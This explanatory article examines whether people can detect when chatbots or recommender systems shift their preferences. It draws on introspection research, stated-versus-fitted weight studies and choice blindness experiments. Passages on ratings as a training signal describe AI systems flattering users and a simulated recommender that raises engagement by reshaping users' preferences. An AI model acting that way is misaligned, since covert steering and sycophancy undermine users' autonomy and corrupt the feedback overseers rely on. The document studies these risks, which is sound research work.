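# Can people tell when an AI system has shifted their preferences?

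## What counts as an AI system shifting someone's preferences?

Chatbots, writing assistants, shopping agents and recommender systems (software that selects which videos, posts or products a person sees) now take part in decisions that people used to make alone or with other people. They answer questions about politics, finish sentences and rank products, and they can change what a person thinks, wants and buys. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment by outside researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. More than 42,000 people in the UK argued about political issues with language models, 19 in all, and their attitudes ended up about 10 points away from a control group's on a scale from 0 to 100.

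Whether people know that their preferences have shifted, and by how much, is a separate question from whether they shifted. It matters in practice because developers train and evaluate many AI systems by asking users what they liked.

### Preferences, beliefs, opinions and choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks one thing above another. A belief concerns a matter of fact, and a choice is an action. An opinion, as pollsters use the term, is a position on a single question, such as how strongly a person agrees that the government should raise fuel tax. Such an opinion usually mixes beliefs about what the tax would do with an evaluation of the results.

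Suppose Nora is choosing between a novel and a biography to read on holiday. She prefers the novel, and asks a chatbot which one to buy. If the chatbot falsely says that the novel is out of print, she will probably buy the biography, but she still prefers the novel and would buy it tomorrow if she saw it in a shop. The chatbot changed a belief and one choice, but not her ranking of the two books. Changing the options on offer can also change what someone chooses without changing their preferences. In the encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange, though she likes apples just as much in both cases.

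Not everyone accepts this separation. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice. Under the simplest rule in the revealed preference tradition that followed, a person who chooses one option when another is available finds the chosen option at least as good. Nora's purchase alone would then show that she finds the biography at least as good as the alternatives. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory completely untenable and defends the view that preferences are all-things-considered evaluations against several philosophers who have challenged him. Cases like Nora's support his view, because under the rule she has a preference that would vanish once someone corrected one false sentence.

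A change in beliefs can change preferences as well as choices. If the answer convinces Nora that the novel's second half is dull, she may now rank the biography higher. In a model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which the encyclopedia sets out, how much a person values each complete state of the world stays fixed, but their preferences between particular options change when they come to think different states are likely. Nora still wants an absorbing book, but she has changed her mind about which book is absorbing. After months of recommendations, she might undergo a deeper change and come to want facts where she used to want stories.

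Researchers disagree about how much apparent preference change is of the deeper kind. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and income, could explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) allows for both possibilities. Its mathematical model of a person using an AI system has separate variables for beliefs and preferences, and divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values.

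### The missing half of the comparison

A preference shift is the difference between what a person prefers after using an AI system and what that person would have preferred without it:

shift = preference with the AI system − preference without it

The form comes from statistics. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) writes the effect of a treatment t on a person u, relative to a control condition c, as Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), where Y is some measured outcome. For Nora, Y might be her rating of the biography out of ten. Nobody can observe both values for the same person, because Nora either asked the chatbot or did not. Holland calls this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

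Comparing Nora's ratings before and after the conversation doesn't measure how much the chatbot shifted her preference, because her rating might have changed without it. Suppose she gave the biography 4 before the conversation and 7 afterwards, but would have given it 6 if she had spent the same half hour reading newspaper reviews. Her rating rose by 3, but the chatbot shifted it by only 1 relative to the reviews. There can also be a shift when her rating stays the same. If a lukewarm answer from the chatbot leaves her at 4 when the reviews would have taken her to 6, the shift is −2, even though Nora sees no change.

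Someone who judges a chatbot's effect by remembering what she wanted earlier assumes that her earlier rating equals the rating she would have now if she had never asked it. Holland calls this a homogeneity assumption. Scientists often have good reason to make the same assumption about laboratory equipment, although they can never fully test it. It is much less reliable for a person who is still making up her mind. An outside observer can't judge the effect on any one individual more reliably, but a randomized comparison can estimate the average shift across a group.

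"Without it" also has to be specified, because, as Holland stresses, the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. Without the chatbot, Nora might have asked a bookseller, searched the web, or bought the novel straight away, and each alternative gives a different shift. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* when choosing a baseline for recommender systems. Their ideal was a user with access to all content and the ability to process it. No such user exists, so they substituted a recommender that shows items at random, and called the resulting drift "natural preference shifts". They also tried the user's initial preferences as a baseline, which they describe as very crude, since people's preferences change anyway. They tested only on simulated users, because researchers can't observe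 real users' true preferences to check an estimate against them. Even the preferences people have after using the system must therefore be inferred from what they say and do.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

The subtraction assumes that Nora has a preference before anyone asks about it. Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked instead of retrieving a stored one. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) reviews some of the evidence. People who first thought about the digits of their social security number gave very different prices for a bottle of wine. In a study by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, participants reported what mattered most in their lives. When they picked from a list, 61.5% chose caring for their children and preparing them for life, but only 4.6% wrote anything similar when they answered in their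 own words.

A gap of that size does not mean that people have no preferences. A parent may care enormously about her children and not think to write it down until a list reminds her. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary influences on prices might have had little effect if the participants had cared more about the matter at the start. Preferences are probably constructed to different degrees, with a preference for a holiday book more constructed than one about a child's upbringing.

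The counterfactual definition still works with a small change. It now compares Nora's answer to a particular question after using the chatbot with the answer she would have given to the same question if she hadn't used it. If the question is worded differently in the two cases, an effect of the wording can be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

The consequences are worse for Nora herself. If she had no settled ranking of the two books when she opened the chatbot, she has no earlier ranking to compare with the new one, which she builds partly from the chatbot's answer. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to report that the option shown to them as their choice is the one they rejected, suggest that even a choice made moments ago can be an unreliable basis for comparison.

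### Four things a person can miss

Asking whether Nora noticed raises four questions: did she notice that the chatbot steered her, did she notice that her preference changed, does she know how much it changed, and does she know what changed it? "Steered" here means that the chatbot pushed her toward one book, whether or not anyone intended the push. Nora may know that her preference changed and still be wrong about the amount or the cause.

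Now suppose the chatbot makes no false statements. It lists the biography first and describes it in three warm sentences, but gives the novel one flat sentence. It also mentions that the biography won a prize. Nora, who would otherwise have preferred and bought the novel, comes to prefer the biography and buys it. Afterwards she might say that the chatbot was obviously pushing the biography, but that she had already been leaning that way. She has noticed the steering without realizing that it changed her preference.

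Or she might say that the chatbot won her over by mentioning the prize, when the order and tone of its answer persuaded her and she would have bought the book without hearing of any prize. She would then know that the chatbot changed her mind but be wrong about which part of its answer did so. She might also describe the reversal of a firm preference as a slight nudge. People can err in the other direction too. Users who distrust chatbots may notice that one is trying to influence them and blame it for a change of mind that would have happened anyway.

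Each question needs different evidence. An outsider can look for steering in the text of the conversation, but finding it does not establish that it worked. Whether the chatbot changed Nora's preference, and by how much, depends on what she would have preferred if she had never asked. To find out which feature of the answer mattered, a researcher would have to vary the order, the tone and the prize separately. The survey question "Did the AI influence you?" combines all of these questions, so a participant who answers "no" could be denying any part of it.

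### Persuasion and manipulation

A shift in preferences is not necessarily harmful. Good arguments and new experiences also change what people want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that users often consent to a recommender changing their preferences, so a system that prevented all change would serve them badly. (A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to enjoy exercise.) *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between preference change in general, permissible change, and outright manipulation.

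El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by the method used. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They use "persuasion" to cover both, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which builds on their work, also treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. Simon uses "persuasion" more narrowly, in a sense closer to everyday speech, to mean offering reasons that a person can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation skips that process by deceiving people.

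El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Persuading someone with sound reasons can also lead to harm. For example, it may lead them to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that it contains an ingredient the child is allergic to.

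One influential view defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) attributes this view to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. If this definition is right, people fail to notice manipulation by definition, and no experiment is needed to test whether they notice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes the weaker claim that manipulation often operates covertly.

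The encyclopedia's counterexamples support the cautious version. Most people would call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, and these are hard for the target to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention must stay hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide that either. Whether an influence was manipulative and whether anyone noticed it are therefore better treated as separate questions.

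Legitimate persuasion can also go at least partly unnoticed. In the AI Security Institute's experiment, models that included more facts in their answers persuaded people more. A person can follow a factual argument closely and still not notice how much it has changed their mind. El-Sayed and colleagues add that long conversations allow persuasion in small steps, some too small to notice.

### Ratings as a training signal

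An approval signal is any rating by a user or a paid rater that developers use to train or judge a system, such as a thumbs up, a satisfaction score, or a choice between two answers. The best-known training method that uses these signals is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare several of a model's answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then adjust the original model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. They use the reward model in place of human raters because people could never rate every answer that training requires. Developers can also use a reward model to pick the best of several finished answers.

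Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If Nora mentions that she has excellent taste in biographies, a sycophantic answer will compliment her taste and endorse a biography she asks about, whatever its merits. Approval signals can encourage this when people rate flattering answers above useful ones, though a rater who recognizes the flattery can mark the answer down.

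Noticing a shift matters beyond cases of flattery because Nora rates the answer after reading it, when it may already have changed her preferences. Her thumbs up is sincere, but she would give it whether the chatbot had found the book that suited her or changed what suited her. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that an approach that aims only to satisfy expressed preferences gives no way to distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want.

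Carroll and colleagues measured a similar gap in a simulation, using engagement instead of ratings. A recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that looked only at the next step. When the researchers scored both systems by the preferences users had at the start, the long-run system got −0.08 and the other got 1.99. The researchers had deliberately built a setting in which shifting preferences raised engagement, so the figures don't show how often this happens on real platforms. They do illustrate how a system can score better on the measure its developers watch while serving people's original preferences worse. Users who notice a push and resent it can express that in their ratings, and training can then discourage it, but users who don't notice will rate the system by the preferences it has given them.

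## Do people know why they prefer what they prefer?

When Nora credits the biography's prize with changing her mind, she is explaining what caused her own preference. Psychologists can test explanations like hers by varying one feature of a situation, measuring how it affects people's choices, and then asking those people what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected the best-known tests of this kind and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices.

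### Identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson presented their most famous experiment as a consumer survey. Interviewers showed 52 passersby a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

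In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pair was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the words had probably affected them. Even these reports were unreliable. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number probably influenced.

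People also named causes that had made no difference. Students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving they found the excerpt, yet 86% of those who read it said it increased the impact. The biography's prize could be a similar case, because it is a memorable detail that sounds as if it should have mattered.

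### Reasons drawn from theories

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people don't observe the causes of their preferences. Instead, people ask themselves, perhaps without realizing it, what would plausibly cause such a preference, and report the answer. Knit and sheerness are more plausible reasons for liking a pair of stockings than its place on a table. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's reasons confabulation. On this theory, people arrive at false accounts in the same way as they arrive at true ones.

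If the theory is right, an outsider with the same general ideas about what influences people should be able to explain someone's judgments as well as that person can. Nisbett and N. Bellows tested this with a job application. They varied five facts about the applicant, including whether she was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants read the file, judged the applicant on four qualities, and said how much each fact had influenced each judgment. Other people, who never saw the file, read a one-line description of each fact and guessed its influence.

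The researchers measured how well these reports matched the real effects using correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For judgments of intelligence, the correlation was 0.94 for participants' reports and 0.98 for the outsiders' guesses. For judgments of how likable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, participants' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

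They acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They also acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people know their own sensations, plans and evaluations better than any observer does. The dispute is about whether Nora, who knows that she now prefers the biography, also knows why.

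### What the shoppers could have been asked

The psychologists E. R. Smith and F. D. Miller objected in 1978 that the interviewers had asked the shoppers about the wrong thing. Newell and Shanks developed this objection in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) and set out four criteria for a sound test of whether people are aware of what influenced them. They fault the stocking study on one of these, relevance. The other verdicts below follow from Nisbett and Wilson's description of their procedure.

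| A sound test is | What this requires | The stocking study |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Things that don't affect the choice, such as embarrassment, don't affect the report either | Doubtful, since people may have feared looking silly |
| Relevant | The question is about the information that drove the choice | Fails, according to Newell and Shanks |
| Immediate | The question comes during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards | Passes, since interviewers asked as soon as people had chosen |
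| Sensitive | People answer under good conditions for remembering, such as with the same items in view | Probably passes, if the stockings were still on display |

The argument about relevance is that the shoppers may have correctly described how they chose. A shopper might inspect the stockings from left to right, compare each pair with the one before, and switch to the new pair if it is no worse. Because the pairs are identical, she would switch every time and end up with the rightmost. She would have chosen by comparing quality, just as she says, and position would have mattered only because it set the order of her comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, whom nobody would describe as unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. The interviewers didn't ask the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs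 one after another, so they couldn't show that the shoppers were unaware of their real method.

This is a good defense of the shoppers' account of how they chose, but it doesn't show that they would notice being steered. A shopkeeper who understood their method could put the pair he wanted to sell on the right, and most shoppers could describe their comparisons accurately without realizing that he had influenced their choice. A chatbot that sets the order in which Nora reads about books could steer her in a similar way.

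*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment of the stocking study, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. According to the paper, only the process is a proper target of introspection, meaning a person's own report of what they prefer, why, and whether it has changed. If that is correct, Nora's introspection could work properly and still fail to detect steering, because steering is one of the causes.

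Another criticism is that the stocking study was bound to produce confabulation. In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article, a philosopher points out that shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of the pairs, so any reason they gave would be wrong. This makes the study a poor test of how well introspection works when people do have reasons. The point is fair, but shoppers often choose between nearly identical products, and a small push can most easily decide those choices.

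Newell and Shanks also cite later experiments in which people explained their own behavior better than observers could, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's claim. In the areas of decision research they reviewed, they found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted their criticism of how researchers had measured awareness, but argued that they understated the evidence for unconscious influence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that nobody had shown that an intelligent unconscious exists, but warned against concluding that there are no unconscious influences at all.

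### Stated weights and fitted weights

A fairer test uses options that really differ, so that people have reasons for their choices. Researchers can then compare each attribute's decision weight, meaning how much it affected a person's choices, with how much the person says it mattered.

Suppose that Nora needs a kettle and cares about price, quality and brand. A cheap kettle scores 0.9 on price (a high score means a low price), 0.4 on quality and 0.2 on brand. An expensive one scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. If her weights are 0.6 for price, 0.3 for quality and 0.1 for brand, she values them as follows:

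cheap kettle: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.68

expensive kettle: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53

Nora buys the cheap kettle. A researcher can learn little from this one purchase, because many different weightings of price, quality and brand would have led to it. If the researcher watches her choose between a hundred pairs of kettles, with these three features varying separately, a computer can search for the weights that best account for all her choices. The researcher then asks Nora to estimate these "fitted weights" herself. The table shows an accurate answer and an inaccurate one.

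| | Price | Quality | Brand | Correlation with fitted weights | Kettle these weights favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted from her choices | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | Cheap |
| Accurate self-report | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.98 | Cheap |
| Inaccurate self-report | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Expensive |

In the last row, Nora believes she buys for quality but mostly buys on price. She might recommend the expensive kettle to a friend and then buy the cheap one herself.

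Early studies of this kind were discouraging. In one from 1972, described by Newell and Shanks, the stated and fitted weights of 13 stockbrokers correlated only 0.34. Newell and Shanks suspect that part of the problem was asking people to put numbers on their weights. In a later study, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of fitted weights, one based on the doctor's own prescribing decisions ten months earlier. The doctors then picked the three charts that seemed most like their own. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

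Another problem was that the early researchers assumed everyone adds up weighted scores, as Nora does above. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that only about 40% of participants did. The rest took shortcuts. They based their choice on one attribute alone, gave equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noted which option was better on each attribute but ignored by how much.

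Morris and colleagues recruited online samples that matched the US population in age, race and gender. In two studies, participants chose between hypothetical homes to rent. In a third, they chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer for one of their picks. Each participant made 100 choices. A table showed nine attributes of each option, which for the homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they made their choices, but did not tell them they would have to describe it later.

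Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each shortcut. The researchers fitted six models to each person's choices, one for the weighted sum and five for the possible combinations of shortcuts. They then averaged the weights across the models, with the models that best explained the person's choices counting most. When they tried the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, it identified the right shortcuts in more than 80% of cases.

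People knew well how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation between a participant's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on one attribute alone and could get a perfect score just by naming it. Excluding everyone who relied on a single attribute lowers the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less good at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% gave a fully correct account of which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

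The researchers also paid other people to watch all of a participant's choices and work out the weights and method behind them. These observers earned more for accurate answers, but the choosers still did better, with an average correlation that was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, this is evidence of self-awareness. Participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against the alternative explanation that choosers relied on general knowledge about themselves, such as knowing that they hate small rooms.

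Decision scientists had expected a lower correlation. When Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 of them, their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80. They were right about method, predicting that 36% of participants would give a fully correct account. Experts seem to doubt people's self-knowledge more than the evidence supports, at least for choices like these.

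Some people described their weights and methods almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers tested predicted who would be accurate, not even people's ratings of their own self-insight. So Nora's feeling that she understands her choices is weak evidence that she does.

The setting also made self-knowledge easier, because every attribute was labeled in its own row of a table and the questions afterwards concerned those same attributes. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it harder to report the influence of something presented less explicitly. The tone of a chatbot's answer is less explicit in this way, since it isn't labeled or listed for the user.

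### A lower estimate

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, found less self-knowledge when they asked Americans to choose schools. In each of their four studies, participants made 14 choices among sets of three hypothetical high schools, described by attributes such as graduation rate and test scores. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlations between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices were mostly around 0.5. Parents of high-school-age children did no better than a general sample.

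Even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't have produced a correlation of 1, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of someone's weights. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights, and got average correlations of 0.69 to 0.79. Real participants' correlations were clearly lower. In 16% to 21% of the choices, their stated weights implied a different school from the weights fitted to their choices.

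The figures of 0.5 and 0.8 aren't directly comparable. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across nine attributes, which measures whether people know what matters most to them. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated a correlation for each attribute across people, which measures whether, for example, those who gave graduation rate more weight than others did also reported giving it more weight. If everyone cares mainly about price and says so, the first kind of correlation will be high, even if nobody can tell whether they care about price more than their neighbors do.

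In one school study that is especially relevant to AI advice, Cash and Oppenheimer added an overall grade for each school from an invented rating website, the Cash Report. Across four versions of the study, the grade received an average of 12% to 17% of the weight in people's choices, but people reported giving it only 6% to 12%. Some of the gap may be an artifact, because random noise in 14 choices can make an ignored attribute seem to have a little weight. Still, the result suggests that people can underestimate how much they follow an outside recommendation, even one they can see on the page.

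### Knowing a weight and knowing that it moved

Suppose Nora asks a chatbot about kettles before buying one, and it talks at length about build quality. The conversation changes the weight she gives price from 0.6 to 0.3 and the weight she gives quality from 0.3 to 0.6, and she buys an expensive kettle. A researcher then asks how much each attribute mattered to her. She correctly answers 0.3 for price, 0.6 for quality and 0.1 for brand. She would get a perfect score in a study like that of Morris and colleagues, but the researcher could not tell from her answer that the chatbot had reversed her priorities.

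Nisbett and Wilson distinguished between being aware of an evaluation and being aware that it has changed. To report a change, Nora would need to know her earlier weights as well as her current ones, and people often misremember their earlier opinions. People can therefore have the good self-knowledge that Morris and colleagues measured and still be completely unaware that they have been steered.

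Some evidence suggests that people can track changes in how much weight they give to different factors. Newell and Shanks describe a 2010 experiment by Maarten Speekenbrink and Shanks in which participants made predictions from several cues whose usefulness changed along the way. Participants adapted, and their reports of how they had changed their reliance on each cue matched their predictions. But their task required them to learn which cues to trust, whereas Nora was only shopping for a kettle and had no particular reason to keep track of how much she cared about quality.

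Morris and colleagues propose a more direct test, which they have not run. Researchers would change how people choose in a way that is hard to predict, such as with subtle visual cues, and then ask them how their choices had changed. Participants could not answer correctly just by reporting their current weights or guessing what usually influences people.

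## Do people notice when their choice has been swapped?

Experiments on choice blindness use a cruder test than the one Morris and colleagues propose. A researcher asks someone to choose between two things, secretly hands them the one they didn't choose, and asks why they chose it. The researcher doesn't have to estimate what the person preferred, because the person has just pointed to it.

### The card trick

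Johansson, Hall and colleagues introduced the method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005). An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one to the participant, who picked it up and explained the choice. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs and explained six of their choices.

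In three of those six cases, the experimenter had hidden a second card, showing the other face, behind the photograph. The experimenter slid the hidden card across and covered the original with a sleeve. About two seconds after the photographs went down, the participant was holding a picture of the woman they had rejected.

Participants immediately objected to 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. The researchers then interviewed them with increasingly pointed questions, described the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped faces. Including swaps identified this way, participants detected no more than 26%. Before revealing the trick, the researchers had also asked participants whether they would notice such a switch, and 84% of those who had missed every swap thought they would.

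The explanations for swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blond woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen, praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Many explanations would have fitted either face. The researchers could show that a particular person's reason was false, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study could show only that shoppers as a group had left out a cause. The two faces also differed, unlike the stockings.

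Nobody had asked the participants to watch for mistakes. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would spot the swaps immediately if they were looking for them. They wanted to know what happens when people have no reason to be suspicious, which is how most people shop or ask for advice.

### Jam, moral principles and votes

In *Magic at the Marketplace*, the same research group (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) tried the trick in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled it again while explaining their choice. The jars were double-ended, according to *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic involving food and drink, so the experimenter could swap the samples by turning the jars upside down. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected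 no more than half.

People might care more about their moral opinions than about jam. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. Participants then turned back to the first page to read out and discuss three of their answers. By then, a strip of paper with the original wording had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two of the three statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should forbid large-scale surveillance of e-mail now appeared to agree that the government should permit it.

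Participants corrected 41.3% of the reversals on the spot and 47.2% in all, not counting neutral ratings, which a reversal doesn't affect. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged which view each person had argued for. Based on the judgments all three agreed on, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

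Almost nobody suspected a trick. People who corrected an answer said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

The results are less consistent for political opinions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's survey answers around the time of a Swedish general election so that the answers appeared to support the opposing camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the alterations, and some changed their voting intentions. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried a similar manipulation in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions.

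### What makes people more likely to object

In the original face experiment, people noticed the swap more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but those given five seconds did no better than those given two. How different the faces looked had no measurable effect on whether people noticed, though it did have an effect in a later face experiment.

In the moral survey, people were also more likely to correct a reversal if they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at catching reversals than others.

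Raising the stakes has had little effect on whether people notice a swap. According to the British Psychological Society's summary of the supermarket study, trying to motivate shoppers made no difference. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues told some German pupils that their headmaster would use their preferences when buying new classroom chairs and other items. When the computer displayed the chair they had rejected, 11.1% of these pupils objected at once, compared with 9.5% of pupils who thought nothing depended on their answers.

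*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), however, describes an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps. This may be because a child who has eaten both chocolate bars many times already has a settled preference, while a prize or a headmaster only gives people a reason to answer carefully. By the same reasoning, Nora should object quickly if a shop sends her the wrong book by her favorite author, and more slowly if she had heard of neither book that morning.

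### What people prefer after a swap

For preference shifts, a swap's effect on later choices matters more than how often people notice it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people, then had them choose from the same pairs again without any swaps. People chose the face they had originally chosen in 93.3% of ordinary pairs, but in only 56.6% of swapped pairs.

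The researchers assigned the swaps without regard to anyone's preferences, so the 37-point gap estimates the average effect of a swap, including swaps that people detected. When people didn't detect a swap, they stuck with their original choice only 43.8% of the time and otherwise chose the face they had first rejected. This figure is harder to interpret because people with weak preferences may be more likely both to miss a swap and to change their minds even without a swap.

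A second experiment tested whether people had come to like the rejected face simply because they had looked at it for longer. The researchers openly gave 20 people the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. These people later repeated their original choice in 78.3% of such pairs, compared with 61.6% among another 20 people after a swap. Believing they had chosen the face therefore seems to have shifted people's preferences beyond any effect of looking at it for longer, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

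The second experiment also suggests that the 37-point gap was somewhat high. In the first experiment, participants rated both faces before choosing again. Without those ratings, the gap between ordinary and swapped pairs fell to 22 points.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, worried that earlier ratings could have favored the supposedly chosen face because people had always rated it first. In their experiment, 32 people in Singapore made 20 choices on a computer, five of which the researchers swapped. Participants objected to 16.9% of the swaps at the time. They rated every face separately, in random order, about six minutes after choosing, and 25 of them did so again about 16 days later.

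The table shows how much higher people rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

| What happened after the choice | About 6 minutes later | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| The person explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| The person explained a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

A swap cut the chosen face's lead in the ratings by almost half, but on average people still preferred the face they had chosen. They rated the rejected face higher in 23.8% of swapped pairs and 14.6% of unswapped pairs, a difference that could have been due to chance. By the second rating, the swap had no visible effect. With only 25 people, a small lasting effect could have gone undetected, but an effect as large as the first seems not to have lasted.

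Changes in political attitudes may last longer. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, the first with 140 people, in which false feedback about earlier answers had lasting effects. In Scientific American, the researchers say they asked people for their views again on the same day and a week later. People who had originally favored higher climate taxes on consumer goods became more likely to be undecided or opposed, and such effects lasted up to a week.

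One possible reason for the difference is that people who have argued for a tax cut can remember their argument, but there is little to remember about why an unfamiliar face looked attractive. A week is still a short time, and *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) claims only that false feedback made American voters see themselves as more open to competing candidates "at least momentarily".

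### Noticing without saying so

All of these detection rates depend on people saying they noticed the swap. Someone who notices but says nothing can't be told apart from someone who missed it. Grassi and colleagues designed two experiments to find this unreported noticing, which is called covert detection.

In the first study, 41 people chose between pairs of color photographs, picking the one they thought others had rated as more beautiful. A computer then showed one photograph for five seconds before the participant explained the choice. In eight of the 30 trials, the computer showed the photograph the participant had rejected. An eye tracker measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that some photographs had been swapped, showed them all 30 pairs, and asked which ones had involved a swap.

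Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time, and the swaps they identified only afterwards brought the total to 92.1%. Ten people never objected during the experiment, yet they later identified about as many swaps as the others did. One of these ten had reacted to the first two swaps with words such as "Huh? I did not choose that", but then gave reasons for the choice anyway.

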